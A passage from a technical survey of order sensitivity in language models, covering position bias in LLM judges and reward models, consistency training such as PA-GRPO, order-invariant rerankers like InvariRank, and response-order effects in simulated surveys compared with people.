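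Stronger judges change their verdict less often when the two answers are swapped. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports flip rates on LLMBar from 32% for Qwen3-1.7B to 12–15% for MiniMax models, and a correlation of −0.957 between accuracy and flip rate across eight judges. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a judge that flips on a pair must be wrong in one of the two orders.

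The direction of the preference has also changed since 2023, at least for some models. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compared pairs of summaries in both orders. Order affected its verdict on 908 pairs. In both orders, it chose whichever summary was shown second on 794 of these pairs and whichever was shown first on one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no preference. A correction that assumes judges favour the first answer would make Haiku's bias worse, but the tie rule works in either direction.

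Benchmarks can hide position bias or reward it. The usual software for running RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, puts the better answer first in every pair, so a judge that always picks the first answer would score 100%. Norman and colleagues avoided this by randomizing the order of each pair.

### Reward models

A reward model that scores X and Y in separate runs satisfies the equation because neither run contains the other answer. Order can still affect its scores if the request contains a list. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models multiple-choice questions with the correct option at A, B, C or D and checked whether the correct answer got the highest reward. The standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions was between 7.6 and 27.7 points on school mathematics questions and between 0.8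 and 15.0 points on MMLU.

They also listed the options within a sentence, without letter labels. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, was 24.3 points more accurate on mathematics when the correct option came first than when it came last. The four newer models generally favoured early options, while the oldest favoured late ones.

A reward model with such a preference could pass it on to the language model it trains. Fein and colleagues raise this risk but didn't train a language model to test it. They did try to repair the reward models without retraining. They averaged a model's internal vectors for answers at one position, subtracted the average for other positions, and removed the resulting direction from every later vector. The standard deviation fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points in the oldest model but barely changed in Skywork-Llama-8B (from 7.6 to 7.7).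 Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Because the method removes only a few directions, order can still affect the reward in other ways.

### Training a judge to be consistent

*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes consistency a training objective. Its method, PA-GRPO, can be applied to a judge. It extends GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several replies to a prompt, scores each one, and makes the replies that beat the group's average more likely.

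1. Put each training pair into both orders and sample eight replies to each, giving 16 replies. (For four-option questions, the method uses the four rotations and the reversed order.)
2. Translate each reply's letter into the answer it stands for.
3. Give each reply +1 if it picks the better answer and −1 if not, with small adjustments for length and format.
4. Match the first reply in one order with the first in the other, the second with the second, and so on. Add 1 to both replies if they pick the same answer, and subtract 1 from both if they don't.
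5. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of all 16 rewards r, and give each reply the advantage (r − μ)/σ. Training raises the probability of replies with a positive advantage and lowers the others.

The shared baseline in step 5 matters most for a judge that always picks the first answer. Suppose X is the better answer. All eight replies are right when X comes first, and all eight are wrong when it comes second. Ordinary GRPO compares replies only within one order, where all the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. With the shared baseline, computed over all 16 replies, the right ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1, so training makes the wrong replies less likely. The consistency reward doesn't help here, because it subtracts 1 from every reply's reward and the baseline cancels it.

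The consistency reward helps once the model sometimes gives matching replies to the same two answers shown in opposite orders. Leaving out the rewards for length and format, a pair of replies earns 4 if both are right, 0 if both are wrong and −2 if they disagree. The model therefore earns more by being wrong in both orders than by being right in only one, so the correctness reward has to keep it accurate.

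The researchers trained the judges on human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, keeping only those where Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places.

| Flip rate, % | MT-Bench: untrained | GRPO | PA-GRPO | RewardBench: untrained | GRPO | PA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.8 | 19.4 | 12.0 | 68.5 | 23.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.7 | 17.5 | 13.6 | 26.2 | 13.3 | 11.1 |
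| Qwen3-32B | 16.6 | 9.4 | 8.4 | 15.7 | 8.6 | 7.9 |

Ordinary GRPO on the same reordered prompts accounts for most of the improvement. For Llama on MT-Bench, adding only the consistency reward to GRPO lowered the flip rate to 16.9%, adding only the shared baseline lowered it to 15.8%, and adding both lowered it to 12.0%. The table also compares an untrained Llama that answered directly with a trained one that reasoned first. When the untrained model reasoned first, its flip rate fell to 31.8%, and the trained model flipped on 14.5% of pairs without reasoning, so training helped in both settings.

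The gaps of about a point for Qwen3-32B are too small to trust, because the paper's accuracy figures are inconsistent by more than that. The paper reports an average accuracy of 81.4% for the trained model on MT-Bench, but also that the model is right in both orders on 74.8% of pairs and changes its verdict on 8.4%. When the verdict changes, the model can be right in only one of the two orders, so its average accuracy can be at most 79.0%.

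PA-GRPO doesn't guarantee invariance because it changes only the model's weights. The causal mask and the position encodings still let the order affect the computation, and the reward covers only the prompts sampled in training. In training, the answers changed places while the letters stayed in alphabetical order. When each answer kept its letter as it moved, the trained Llama flipped on 54.5% of JudgeBench pairs. PINE instead alters a trained model's attention mask to try to remove order from the computation.

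Developers can combine training with the tie rule. The rule guarantees that the verdict doesn't depend on the order of the answers, and training reduces the number of ties. For Llama 3.1 8B on MT-Bench, ties caused by disagreement between the two orders would fall from 74.8% of pairs to 12.0%, though each verdict would still take two runs.

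## Shuffling the candidates given to a reranker or recommender

Search engines and recommender systems also use language models to compare items, but in lists of 20 to 100 instead of pairs. Running a large model on every document or product would take too much computation, so a fast first stage selects candidates, for example with BM25, a formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query. A language model, called the reranker, then puts the candidates in a better order. In listwise reranking, one prompt contains many candidates, and the model returns either a ranking or a score for each.

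The scores should be equivariant, so shuffling the candidates should not change the final ranking. As with retrieved passages, this assumes that the order carries no information, which is true of a random shuffle but not of the first stage's ranking.

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Rankers for Recommender Systems*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to use a person's history of films or games to rank 20 candidates, including the one the person chose next. The ranking was much worse when that item was listed among the last few candidates in the prompt. Shuffling the history made little difference, even though its order carries information.

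### Ranking a long list through a sliding window

Models in 2023 could read only about 20 passages at a time, while the first retrieval stage typically returned 100. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023) introduced RankGPT, which solves this with a sliding window. The model first ranks the last w passages of the list. The window then moves s places towards the front and the model ranks again, repeating until the window reaches the top. Only the best w − s passages of each window go on to the next (Zhang, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2023, *Rank-without-GPT*).

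Suppose the first stage returns eight documents in exactly the wrong order, from H (the least relevant) to A (the most relevant). The window size is w = 4, the step size is s = 2, and the model ranks every window perfectly.

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | H | G | F | E | D | C | B | A |
| After ranking places 5–8 | H | G | F | E | A | B | C | D |
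| After ranking places 3–6 | H | G | A | B | E | F | C | D |
| After ranking places 1–4 | A | B | G | H | E | F | C | D |

The third-best document, C, finishes seventh and the worst finishes fourth. Only two documents from each window move on to the next, so C drops out in the first window because A and B beat it. A document that starts first or second appears only in the last window, so it can't finish below fourth, and one that starts third or fourth can't finish below sixth. If the list had started in the right order, it would have stayed in that order, so the same flawless model gives two different rankings of the same documents.

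A perfect model still gets the first w − s places right, whatever the starting order. *Zero-Shot Listwise Document Reranking with a Large Language Model* (2023) similarly notes that when the window moves by half its length, one round can bring half a window of documents to the top but can't fully reorder the list.

RankGPT used w = 20 and s = 10 on 100 passages, so a perfect model would always find the best ten, but GPT-3.5 did not. The table gives its nDCG@10 on 43 web-search queries. This score runs from 0 to 100 and gives credit for relevant documents in the top ten, with more credit for higher places.

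| Starting order | nDCG@10 after reranking |
|---|---|
| BM25 | 65.8 |
| BM25 reversed | 32.8 |
| Random | 25.2 |

BM25's own order scored 50.6 without any reranking, so reranking improved on BM25 when it started from that order and did far worse than BM25 when it started from the shuffled one. Errors inside the windows must be the cause, because the window's limits affect only places below the tenth. These errors accumulate for documents that start low. A passage in the last ten places reaches the top ten only if the model ranks it in the upper half of nine windows in a row. If a relevant passage has a 90% chance of doing so in each window, it reaches the top ten only 39% of the time, while a passage that starts in the top ten has to pass only one window.

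Models that accept longer inputs can rank all 100 passages in one prompt. *Sliding Windows Are Not the End* (2024) found that this was more efficient than using a sliding window, but gave worse rankings unless the model was fine-tuned for the task. With fine-tuning, the rankings were better than the sliding window's. A single prompt avoids the window's limits, but the order of the passages can still affect the ranking.

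### How much a shuffle changes the ranking

One way to compare two rankings is to find the share of candidate pairs they put in opposite orders. This share is 0% for identical rankings and about 50% for unrelated ones. Most papers instead report Kendall's τ, which equals 1 minus twice this share if there are no ties.

Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, gave lists of 25 films or books, each in 20 random orders, to three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They computed rankings from the models' probabilities without sampling any text, so all the variation came from the input order. Without any correction, the rankings from two shuffles of the same list disagreed on the order of 15% to 21% of the 300 pairs of items, on average.

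Bito and colleagues also tested STELLA, which estimates how a candidate's input position affects its chance of being picked and corrects for that effect. It put a relevant item in the top five more often than the other methods in all six combinations of model and dataset. In the setting where they checked, candidates from every input position also reached the top five about equally often. Yet more than 43% of the pairs switched order in its rankings between two shuffles, so an even average can hide many individual changes, as with accuracy spread and flip rate.

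The most consistent method repeatedly had the model pick the best candidate, removed it and shuffled the rest. It reversed 8% to 12% of pairs but took 25 runs for 25 candidates. *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Bito, Ren and He, 2025) had proposed this kind of iterative selection a year earlier.

### Similar quality, different decisions

People who use a reranker often act on its scores. For instance, a law firm might review every document that scores above a cutoff. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) measured how often such decisions change when only the order of the candidates changes.

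The researchers used 18 search collections, two of them private legal ones. BM25 supplied 100 passages per query, and the model scored them in five prompts of 20. Each passage's score was an average of the grades from 0 to 3, weighted by the model's probabilities. The researchers tuned a cutoff for each collection on half its queries. On the other half, they shuffled the passages ten times and compared the sets of passages that scored above the cutoff. They measured overlap as the number of passages in both sets divided by the number in at least one. In a separate test, the scorer ranked ten passages for a question, and another language model answered it from the top five.

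| Scorer | nDCG@10 | Pairs reversed, % | Overlap of kept sets | Answers changed, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 37.0 | 29.8 | 0.44 | 22.1 |
| Trained on one order | 44.9 | 20.9 | 0.66 | 17.7 |
| Trained on order-averaged labels | 45.5 | 13.0 | 0.74 | 14.9 |
| DebiasFirst | 45.4 | 12.8 | 0.76 | 16.4 |
| Trained on shuffled copies | 45.5 | 12.9 | 0.76 | 16.2 |
| Trained for consistency | 45.9 | 8.3 | 0.84 | 12.5 |
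| GPT-5.4 | 46.8 | – | 0.71 | 9.4 |

All five trained versions of Qwen3-4B score within one point of each other on nDCG@10, but the overlap between the sets of passages each version keeps under two shuffles ranges from 0.66 to 0.84. If every set had ten passages, the two sets would share about eight passages at an overlap of 0.66 and about nine at 0.84.

Frohmann and colleagues also write that ranking quality does not predict how much decisions change. Their five trained scorers are weak evidence for this, since their order on quality is almost the same as their order on overlap. GPT-5.4 is better evidence because it has the best nDCG@10 in the table but a lower overlap than four of those five small scorers. The researchers also compared seven systems of similar quality on each collection, and on 11 of the 18, the system with the best ranking quality did not have the highest overlap.

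GPT-5.4's low rate of changed answers depends partly on how the software breaks ties. Nearly half of its candidate pairs had tied scores. The rate was 9.4% when the software broke ties by a rule that ignores the prompt order, and 20.0% when it left tied passages in that order. Developers can therefore remove some order sensitivity just by sorting ties on something fixed, such as a document number.

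The five prompts normally take passages 1–20, 21–40 and so on, so the strongest candidates compete with each other in the first prompt. Assigning passages to the prompts in rotation raised the untrained model's nDCG@10 from 37.0 to 42.2, but the overlap stayed at 0.44.

The consistency training in the table adds a penalty for disagreement between shuffles. The model scores the same 20 passages in two random orders. Write s₁(d) and s₂(d) for the two scores of passage d, s̄(d) for their average and y(d) for the target score. Training minimises

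mean over d of (s₁(d) − y(d))² + λ × ½ [mean of (s₁(d) − s̄(d))² + mean of (s₂(d) − s̄(d))²].

The first part of the objective keeps the scores accurate, and the second pulls the two scores together. With a large λ and no first part, the model could satisfy the objective by giving every passage the same score. The training doesn't guarantee invariance, since 8.3% of pairs were reversed, but the trained scorer needs only one run per prompt. Its overlap from a single run was 0.84, higher than the untrained model's 0.71 after averaging scores over ten shuffles.

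### Does instability under some shuffles predict instability under others?

A company could have the model rank each list twice, with the candidates in a different order each time, and spend extra computation only on lists where the two rankings disagree. This makes sense only if disagreement between two orders predicts how the model behaves under others. *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?* (Du, 2026) tested whether it does, using Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on 1,452 lists of 20 items from the recommendation datasets MovieLens and KuaiRec.

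Du turns each ranking into a vector x with one entry per candidate. The candidate at rank r gets 1/log₂(1 + r), candidates below the tenth place get zero, and the entries are then rescaled to add up to one. The instability of m rankings is their average squared distance from their mean x̄:

Vₘ = (1/m) Σ ‖x⁽ˢ⁾ − x̄‖².

For every list, Du computed V₂ from two orderings and V₄ from four, then calculated the rank correlation between V₂ and V₄ across lists. The four orderings were all new in one version and included the two used for V₂ in the other.

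| Correlation of V₂ with V₄ | Four new orderings | Both old orderings included |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MovieLens | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Qwen, KuaiRec | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Mistral, MovieLens | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Mistral, KuaiRec | −0.06 | 0.60 |

The high correlations come mostly from counting the same rankings twice. If A is the first pair of rankings, B is the second and μ denotes the mean of a pair, then

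V₄ = ½V₂(A) + ½V₂(B) + ¼‖μ(A) − μ(B)‖².

V₄ therefore contains half of V₂(A). If every ranking vector were pure noise, drawn from the same normal distribution for every list, the three terms would be independent and equally variable, and V₂(A) would still correlate with V₄ at 1/√3, or about 0.58. Du's values of 0.60 to 0.72 are not far above that.

Two orderings give a very noisy measurement, so the low correlations in the first column don't show that all lists are equally unstable. Using four orderings for the first measurement raised the correlation for Mistral on MovieLens from 0.28 to 0.42, but the correlation stayed below 0.15 in the other three cases. Du had only eight fixed orderings, so couldn't test larger samples. Larger models may also behave differently.

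Predicting that a ranking will change also doesn't establish whether it will improve. V₂ predicted how far the ranking would move if the developer combined the rankings from four new orderings, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.43. It did not predict whether this would bring the balance of popular and less popular items closer to a target based on relevance, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.03. Du then simulated using extra runs on the most unstable lists. In 7 of 12 settings, some simpler policy was at least as good on compute and both quality measures, and better on at least one of the three.

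### Scoring candidates that can't see each other

*One Pass, Any Order* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) presents InvariRank, a reranker whose computation doesn't depend on the order of the candidates. It uses an ordinary language model but changes the attention mask and position numbers. The prompt contains a shared context (an instruction and the user's history) followed by the candidates. A candidate's score is the average log probability that the model gives to the tokens of its description.

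In an unmodified model, the causal mask and the rotary encoding both let candidate order affect each candidate's score. InvariRank removes both effects.

1. The mask lets tokens in the shared context draw only on earlier tokens in that context. A candidate's tokens can draw on the shared context and on earlier tokens of the same candidate, but not on other candidates.
2. Every candidate starts at the same position number, right after the shared context. If the context has 500 tokens, every candidate starts at 501. With ordinary numbering and candidates of 20 tokens each, the fifth would start at 581.

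These two changes make the scores equivariant. The shared context never draws on a candidate, so shuffling the candidates leaves its vectors unchanged. A candidate's tokens start with the same content and position numbers in every ordering, and they draw only on the context and each other, so the first layer gives them the same vectors. The same reasoning applies to each later layer. The score of candidate cᵢ therefore depends only on the shared context H and the candidate itself, sᵢ = g(H, cᵢ), and the ranking is the same for all n! orderings if ties are broken by a fixed rule. Bito and colleagues present this as a property of the construction, without a separate theorem.

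The equation also shows that the model computes the same function as one that scores each candidate in its own prompt, although it does so in one run. A candidate's score therefore can't depend on the others in the list, so the model can't, for example, rank a film lower because a better one of the same kind is available.

Candidates affect each other only during training. For each pair in which candidate i is more relevant than candidate j, the training objective adds the penalty

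|ΔnDCGᵢⱼ| × log(1 + exp(−σ(sᵢ − sⱼ))),

where σ is a constant and ΔnDCGᵢⱼ is the change in nDCG from swapping the two. The penalty is large when the less relevant candidate has the higher score and the mistake matters for the top of the list.

Bito and colleagues compared InvariRank with an ordinary reranker that they fine-tuned with the same objective. Each list had 25 candidates.

| Model and data | nDCG@10: ordinary | nDCG@10: InvariRank | Pairs reversed, %: ordinary | Pairs reversed, %: InvariRank |
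|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, films | 84.9 | 81.7 | 5.7 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, books | 41.1 | 38.7 | 11.2 | 0.8 |
| Mistral 7B, films | 87.0 | 85.2 | 6.2 | 0.3 |
| Mistral 7B, books | 46.2 | 41.7 | 13.0 | 0.8 |

InvariRank scores 1.8 to 4.6 points lower than the ordinary reranker. It reverses far fewer pairs, though by the argument above it should reverse none. The paper doesn't explain the remaining reversals, but rounding is a likely cause, since a tiny change in the scores can swap two nearly tied candidates.

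Both rerankers need one run per list. Aggregating three shuffles with an untrained reranker takes three runs and repeated selection takes 25, and both methods ranked much worse than the trained models. The paper reports no running times, so it doesn't show whether the changed mask makes a run slower or faster.

Most of the effect comes from the mask. With Llama on the film data, changing only the mask left 4.0% of pairs reversed, while changing only the position numbers left 23%. Changing only the position numbers also produced poor rankings, perhaps because candidates could still attend to one another while sharing position numbers.

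The accuracy a reranker loses by scoring each candidate separately seems to depend on the task. Frohmann and colleagues ran one trained model with a single candidate per prompt and then with many. They found no measurable difference on passage search, but on questions that need two passages, putting all ten candidates in one prompt raised nDCG@10 by 4.3 points. SetRank, a ranking network from 2020, lets candidates influence each other while still treating them as an unordered set.

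### Who could profit from the order

If the order of the candidates affects the ranking, anyone who can influence that order can promote an item without improving it. In *Ranked by Position*, Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026) measured the extent of this vulnerability in eight rerankers of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that recommend films, books and fashion. Among items that the user had no recorded interest in, they counted those whose average rank was outside the top five but that some ordering of the same candidates could move into the top five.

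For a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, this was possible for 12% of the items on films, 30% on fashion and 48% on books. The highest figure for any reranker was 57%, on books. Larger models were not clearly less affected. The effect was greatest where the data contained the least information about the user's taste, which suggests that position matters more when the model has little other information, although the study can't establish that this is the cause.

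A high percentage here doesn't mean that reordering can turn a hopeless item into a top recommendation, because an item that usually ranks sixth has to move only one place to count. The study also assumes that the person who wants to promote an item controls the order in which the reranker receives the candidates, which a seller on a large platform usually doesn't. The risk is more realistic for shared reranking services whose clients send the list themselves. A platform could remove the seller's influence by always ordering the candidates itself, but its rankings would still depend on that order.

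Telling the model to ignore the order did not help. Zhang and colleagues tried five such instructions on the film data, and the share of items that could be promoted stayed between 12.0% and 13.0%. Training on shuffled lists left the share at 11.7%. The InvariRank design and a training penalty for disagreement between orderings, similar to the one by Frohmann and colleagues, worked much better.

| | Films: nDCG@10 | Films: promotable, % | Books: nDCG@10 | Books: promotable, % | Fashion: nDCG@10 | Fashion: promotable, % |
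|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reranker | 82.9 | 12.0 | 61.8 | 48.0 | 44.9 | 29.7 |
| Consistency penalty | 77.7 | 0.7 | 55.2 | 6.7 | 42.4 | 4.7 |
| InvariRank design | 78.4 | 0.0 | 51.0 | 0.0 | 42.4 | 0.3 |

On books, the InvariRank design lowered nDCG@10 by 10.8 points, compared with 2.4 points for the same language model in the original paper. The two studies built their candidate lists differently, so the loss from invariance on one dataset may not hold for another. The 0.3% on fashion is one item out of 300.

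Zhang and colleagues also found that a simple shuffle test can identify the rerankers with the largest share of promotable items. Across 24 combinations of model and product domain, the average Kendall's τ between shuffles had a correlation of −0.97 with that share, and −0.78 after adjusting for differences between domains. This is compatible with Du's result because averaging over 2,000 lists gives a fairly reliable measure of a model's instability in a given domain, while two orderings of a single list give little information about that list.

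## Reversing the response options of a survey: models and people

Opinion polls have no correct answers, and people also change their responses when the options are reordered. Survey researchers have studied this effect for decades, so surveys can be used to compare the order sensitivity of language models with that of people. The comparison is useful because some social scientists now use language models in place of human respondents. If reordering the options changed a model's answers in the same way as people's, its order sensitivity would make it a better substitute.

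### How order affects people

People remember a question they have just answered, so researchers can't ask it again with the options reversed. Instead, they run a split-ballot experiment, assigning respondents at random to one of two versions of the questionnaire and comparing the groups. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser's book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981) describes experiments on the form, wording and context of questions. A split ballot shows how much the share choosing each option changes, but not the flip rate, the proportion of individuals who would have changed their answer.

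In *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (1987), Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin proposed that some respondents settle for the first option that seems acceptable instead of weighing them all. Readers usually start at the top of a list, so a printed questionnaire should favour early options (primacy). When an interviewer reads the options aloud, the last one is freshest in memory and respondents consider it first, so a telephone poll should favour late options (recency).

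The theory also links the size of the effect to the share of respondents who take this shortcut. Suppose a printed questionnaire asks how important having children is for a fulfilling life. Suppose also that 90% of respondents weigh all the options, and 30% of those choose "essential", while the other 10% tick whatever comes first. "Essential" then gets 0.9 × 30% + 10% = 37% when it is first and 27% when it is last. This 10-point shift equals the share of respondents who take the shortcut, regardless of how the others answer. It would be smaller if some of the people taking the shortcut found the first option unacceptable and read on.

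Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, describe the effects in people as "generally modest" and write that recency is more common than primacy in surveys. They cite Krosnick and Alwin, and a 2007 study by Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues of two-option questions presented orally. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, cite research that found primacy in mail questionnaires. They also cite evidence that changes to a question have less effect on people who are confident of their opinions.

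### Census questions and the letter A

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey to 43 models. The models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. For each question, they took the probability of each answer letter as the next token and rescaled these probabilities to add up to one. They then repeated the question with the options in other orders but kept the letters in alphabetical order. For most models, they tested every order when a question had up to six options and at most 5,000 orders when it had more. For OpenAI's models, they tested at most 50 orders.

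They measured the preference for A as the average probability a model gave that letter over all orders of the options, minus 1/k for a question with k options. A model that responds only to the content of the options scores zero, because each option is labeled A equally often. All the models had a substantial preference for A. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and instruction tuning did not weaken it.

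In these prompts A was always the first option, so the models' preference for it could have been a primacy effect. But when the researchers moved the letter A to random places in the list, a substantial preference for it remained. The preference was therefore at least partly label bias, unlike human primacy, which favours the top of the list whatever its label. Zheng and colleagues also found label bias in GPT-3.5-turbo on exam questions.

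Averaged over the orders, the answers of the base models, which were trained only to predict text, were almost uniform on every question. A preference for letters alone would produce this result. If a model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1 whatever the options are, "Male" gets 0.9 when it is listed as A and 0.1 when it is listed as B, which averages to 0.5. In general, each option appears at each letter in the same number of orders, so its average probability is the average over the k letters, 1/k. The US population's answers are far from uniform on some questions. For example, most people answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months.

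Instruction-tuned models gave less uniform answers, but these were mostly no closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

This uniformity can make a model seem to represent some groups of people better than others. Suppose one group splits 52 to 48 on a question and another splits 80 to 20. A model that gives each option 50% is 2 points away from the first group and 30 from the second, although its answers contain no information about either. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models nearly always appeared most similar to the groups with the most evenly divided answers, both in the census data and in opinion surveys that earlier studies had used to measure whose views models represent.

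### Reversed options and misspelled words

Tjuatja and colleagues took 271 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel and reversed the order of each question's options. Nine models from 2023 answered both versions of each question 50 times. The researchers also made changes that hardly affect people, such as shuffling the inner letters of each word ("Wloud you faovr"). The table gives the average shift in the replies, in percentage points. For reversal, positive values mean a shift toward primacy, which the paper treats as the human pattern.

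| Model | Options reversed | Inner letters shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +24.9 | −0.3 (n.s.) |
| Llama 2 13B | +45.8 | +11.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | +5.1 | +3.2 (n.s.) |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | −9.8 | +12.7 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | −9.3 | +10.8 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | −0.5 (n.s.) | +15.0 |
| Solar (tuned Llama 2 70B) | −9.7 | +8.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.7 (n.s.) | +16.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | −11.1 | +11.9 |

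(n.s. = not statistically significant)

Only the three base models shifted in the human direction, and two of them shifted much further than people did. A shift of 45.8 points corresponds to about 46% of respondents ticking the first option without weighing the others. The chat models and GPT-3.5 either shifted the other way or did not shift significantly. Shuffling the inner letters of words changed the answers of five of the nine models more than reversing the options did.

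The signs in the reversal column are less certain than the sizes, because the formula printed in the paper doesn't measure primacy. It takes the count for option d in the reversed question and subtracts the count for option a in the original. The researchers had mapped the reversed replies back to the original order, so the formula, taken literally, compares two different options, each shown first. A model that always picked the first of four options would score zero.

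The two smaller base models also differed from people in a way that doesn't depend on the sign of the shift. Tjuatja and colleagues measured a model's uncertainty on each question by how evenly its replies were spread over the options. The correlation between this uncertainty and the size of the shift was −0.85 for Llama 2 7B and −0.78 for Llama 2 13B. Reversal therefore moved these models' replies most when they were most concentrated on one option, whereas confident people are the least affected. A fixed preference for a letter or a place would produce this result. A model that always replies "A" looks completely certain, and reversing the options moves all its replies to a different option. For the two GPT-3.5 models, the correlation was weakly positive, at about 0.37.

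### Simulated respondents

Williams and colleagues reversed the response scales of questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and political attitudes. They simulated ten groups of people with Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, either by telling it in the prompt which group to answer for or by using OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the model, each fine-tuned on Reddit posts from one group. The model answered each question 500 times per group, with the scale reversed in half the samples. The table shows average answers for three of the groups, where 0 is the first option on the original scale and 1 is the last. The researchers converted answers on reversed scales to the original scale before averaging.

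| Simulated group | Prompt: original scale | Prompt: reversed | OpinionGPT: original scale | OpinionGPT: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Conservatives | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| People from the Middle East | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.25 |

Reversing the scale changed the average answer across all groups by about 0.20 of the scale's range. A five-point scale has four steps, so that is about 0.8 of a step. Answers were higher on the original scale, which is consistent with a preference for late options. The same average shift would arise if 20% of the replies always went to the last option and the rest ignored order, or if most replies moved one step towards the end of the list.

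A researcher who used only one order could easily mistake this effect for a difference in opinion. With the prompting method, the averages for simulated liberals and conservatives were 0.04 apart on the original scale, and reversing the scale moved them by 0.22 and 0.17 respectively. The averages pool questions on many topics, so differences in opposite directions may have cancelled out, but a shift of 0.20 is still large compared with most plausible differences of opinion. The effect appeared with both methods of simulation, so Williams and colleagues attribute it to the underlying model and suggest that the model's small size may be one reason for it.

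Other models also favour late options. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, cites a study by Rupprecht and colleagues that simulated 334,800 interviews with 18 models, also on World Values Survey questions, and found this recency effect in almost all the models. In the census study, models instead preferred A, which was normally the first option. The way researchers collect answers may explain some of the difference. The census study used the probabilities of letters, while Williams and colleagues asked the model to copy out its chosen option.

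In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) tested how the method of collecting answers affects simulated surveys. Ten open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters predicted the answers of individual respondents in four surveys of political attitudes from the United States and Germany. Each question appeared in four versions, with the options in the original or reversed order and with or without letters. The table gives the agreement between the versions as Fleiss's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

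| Method | 1–3 billion parameters | 7–8 billion | 32–70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the first token | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Model restricted to writing a valid option | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Free text, which the model then classifies | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

Larger models answered much more consistently when they wrote out an option or a free answer, but not when the researchers used the probabilities of the first token. These figures combine the effects of reversing the options and removing the letters, so they don't show how much reversal alone mattered.

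Ahnert and colleagues argue that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because a short description of a person rarely determines how that person votes. But a model can represent this uncertainty by assigning a probability of 60% to one party and 40% to another in both orders of the options. Random sampling also lowers the agreement between single replies, so a κ below 1 is not in itself evidence of order sensitivity.

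### Changing the order of the questions

Reversing a question's options leaves the question and the choices the same, but swapping two questions changes which one respondents answer with the other fresh in their minds. The first question may remind them of something relevant to the second, so survey questions are not exchangeable in the way that exam options usually are.

In September 1997, the polling company Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half the respondents rated Clinton first and half rated Gore first.

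| Rated honest and trustworthy, % | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50 | 57 |
| Gore | 68 | 60 |

The gap between the two men was 18 points when each was asked about first and 3 points when each was asked about second. But the share of respondents who gave different answers to the two questions hardly changed, at 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other.

This near-match is an example of the QQ equality, short for "quantum question". Call the two yes-or-no questions A and B. Write p_AB(yes, no) for the probability that a respondent who hears A first answers yes to A and no to B, and p_BA(yes, no) for the probability that one who hears B first answers yes to B and no to A. The equality is

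p_AB(yes, no) + p_AB(no, yes) = p_BA(yes, no) + p_BA(no, yes).

The left side is the probability that the two answers differ when A comes first, and the right side is the probability that they differ when B comes first. The probability that the answers match must therefore also be equal in both orders. Kang reports that Wang and colleagues found the equality to hold approximately in 72 human datasets, mostly national surveys. The equality is a weaker requirement than order invariance, which would require all four combinations of answers to keep their probabilities. Under invariance, Clinton's rating could not have risen from 50% to 57%.

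Wang and Busemeyer derived the equality from a model of judgement that uses the mathematics of quantum measurement. In their model, answering the first question changes the state that determines the answer to the second. The equality follows without fitted parameters, so its agreement with survey data counts as evidence for the model. But Kang proves that a simple rule from ordinary probability also satisfies the equality exactly.

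Suppose a respondent answers the first question yes with probability p_A if it is A, and p_B if it is B. On the second question, they repeat their first answer with probability r, and otherwise answer as they would have if that question had come first. The two answers can then differ only if the respondent doesn't repeat, so the probability that they differ when A comes first is

(1 − r) × [p_A(1 − p_B) + (1 − p_A)p_B].

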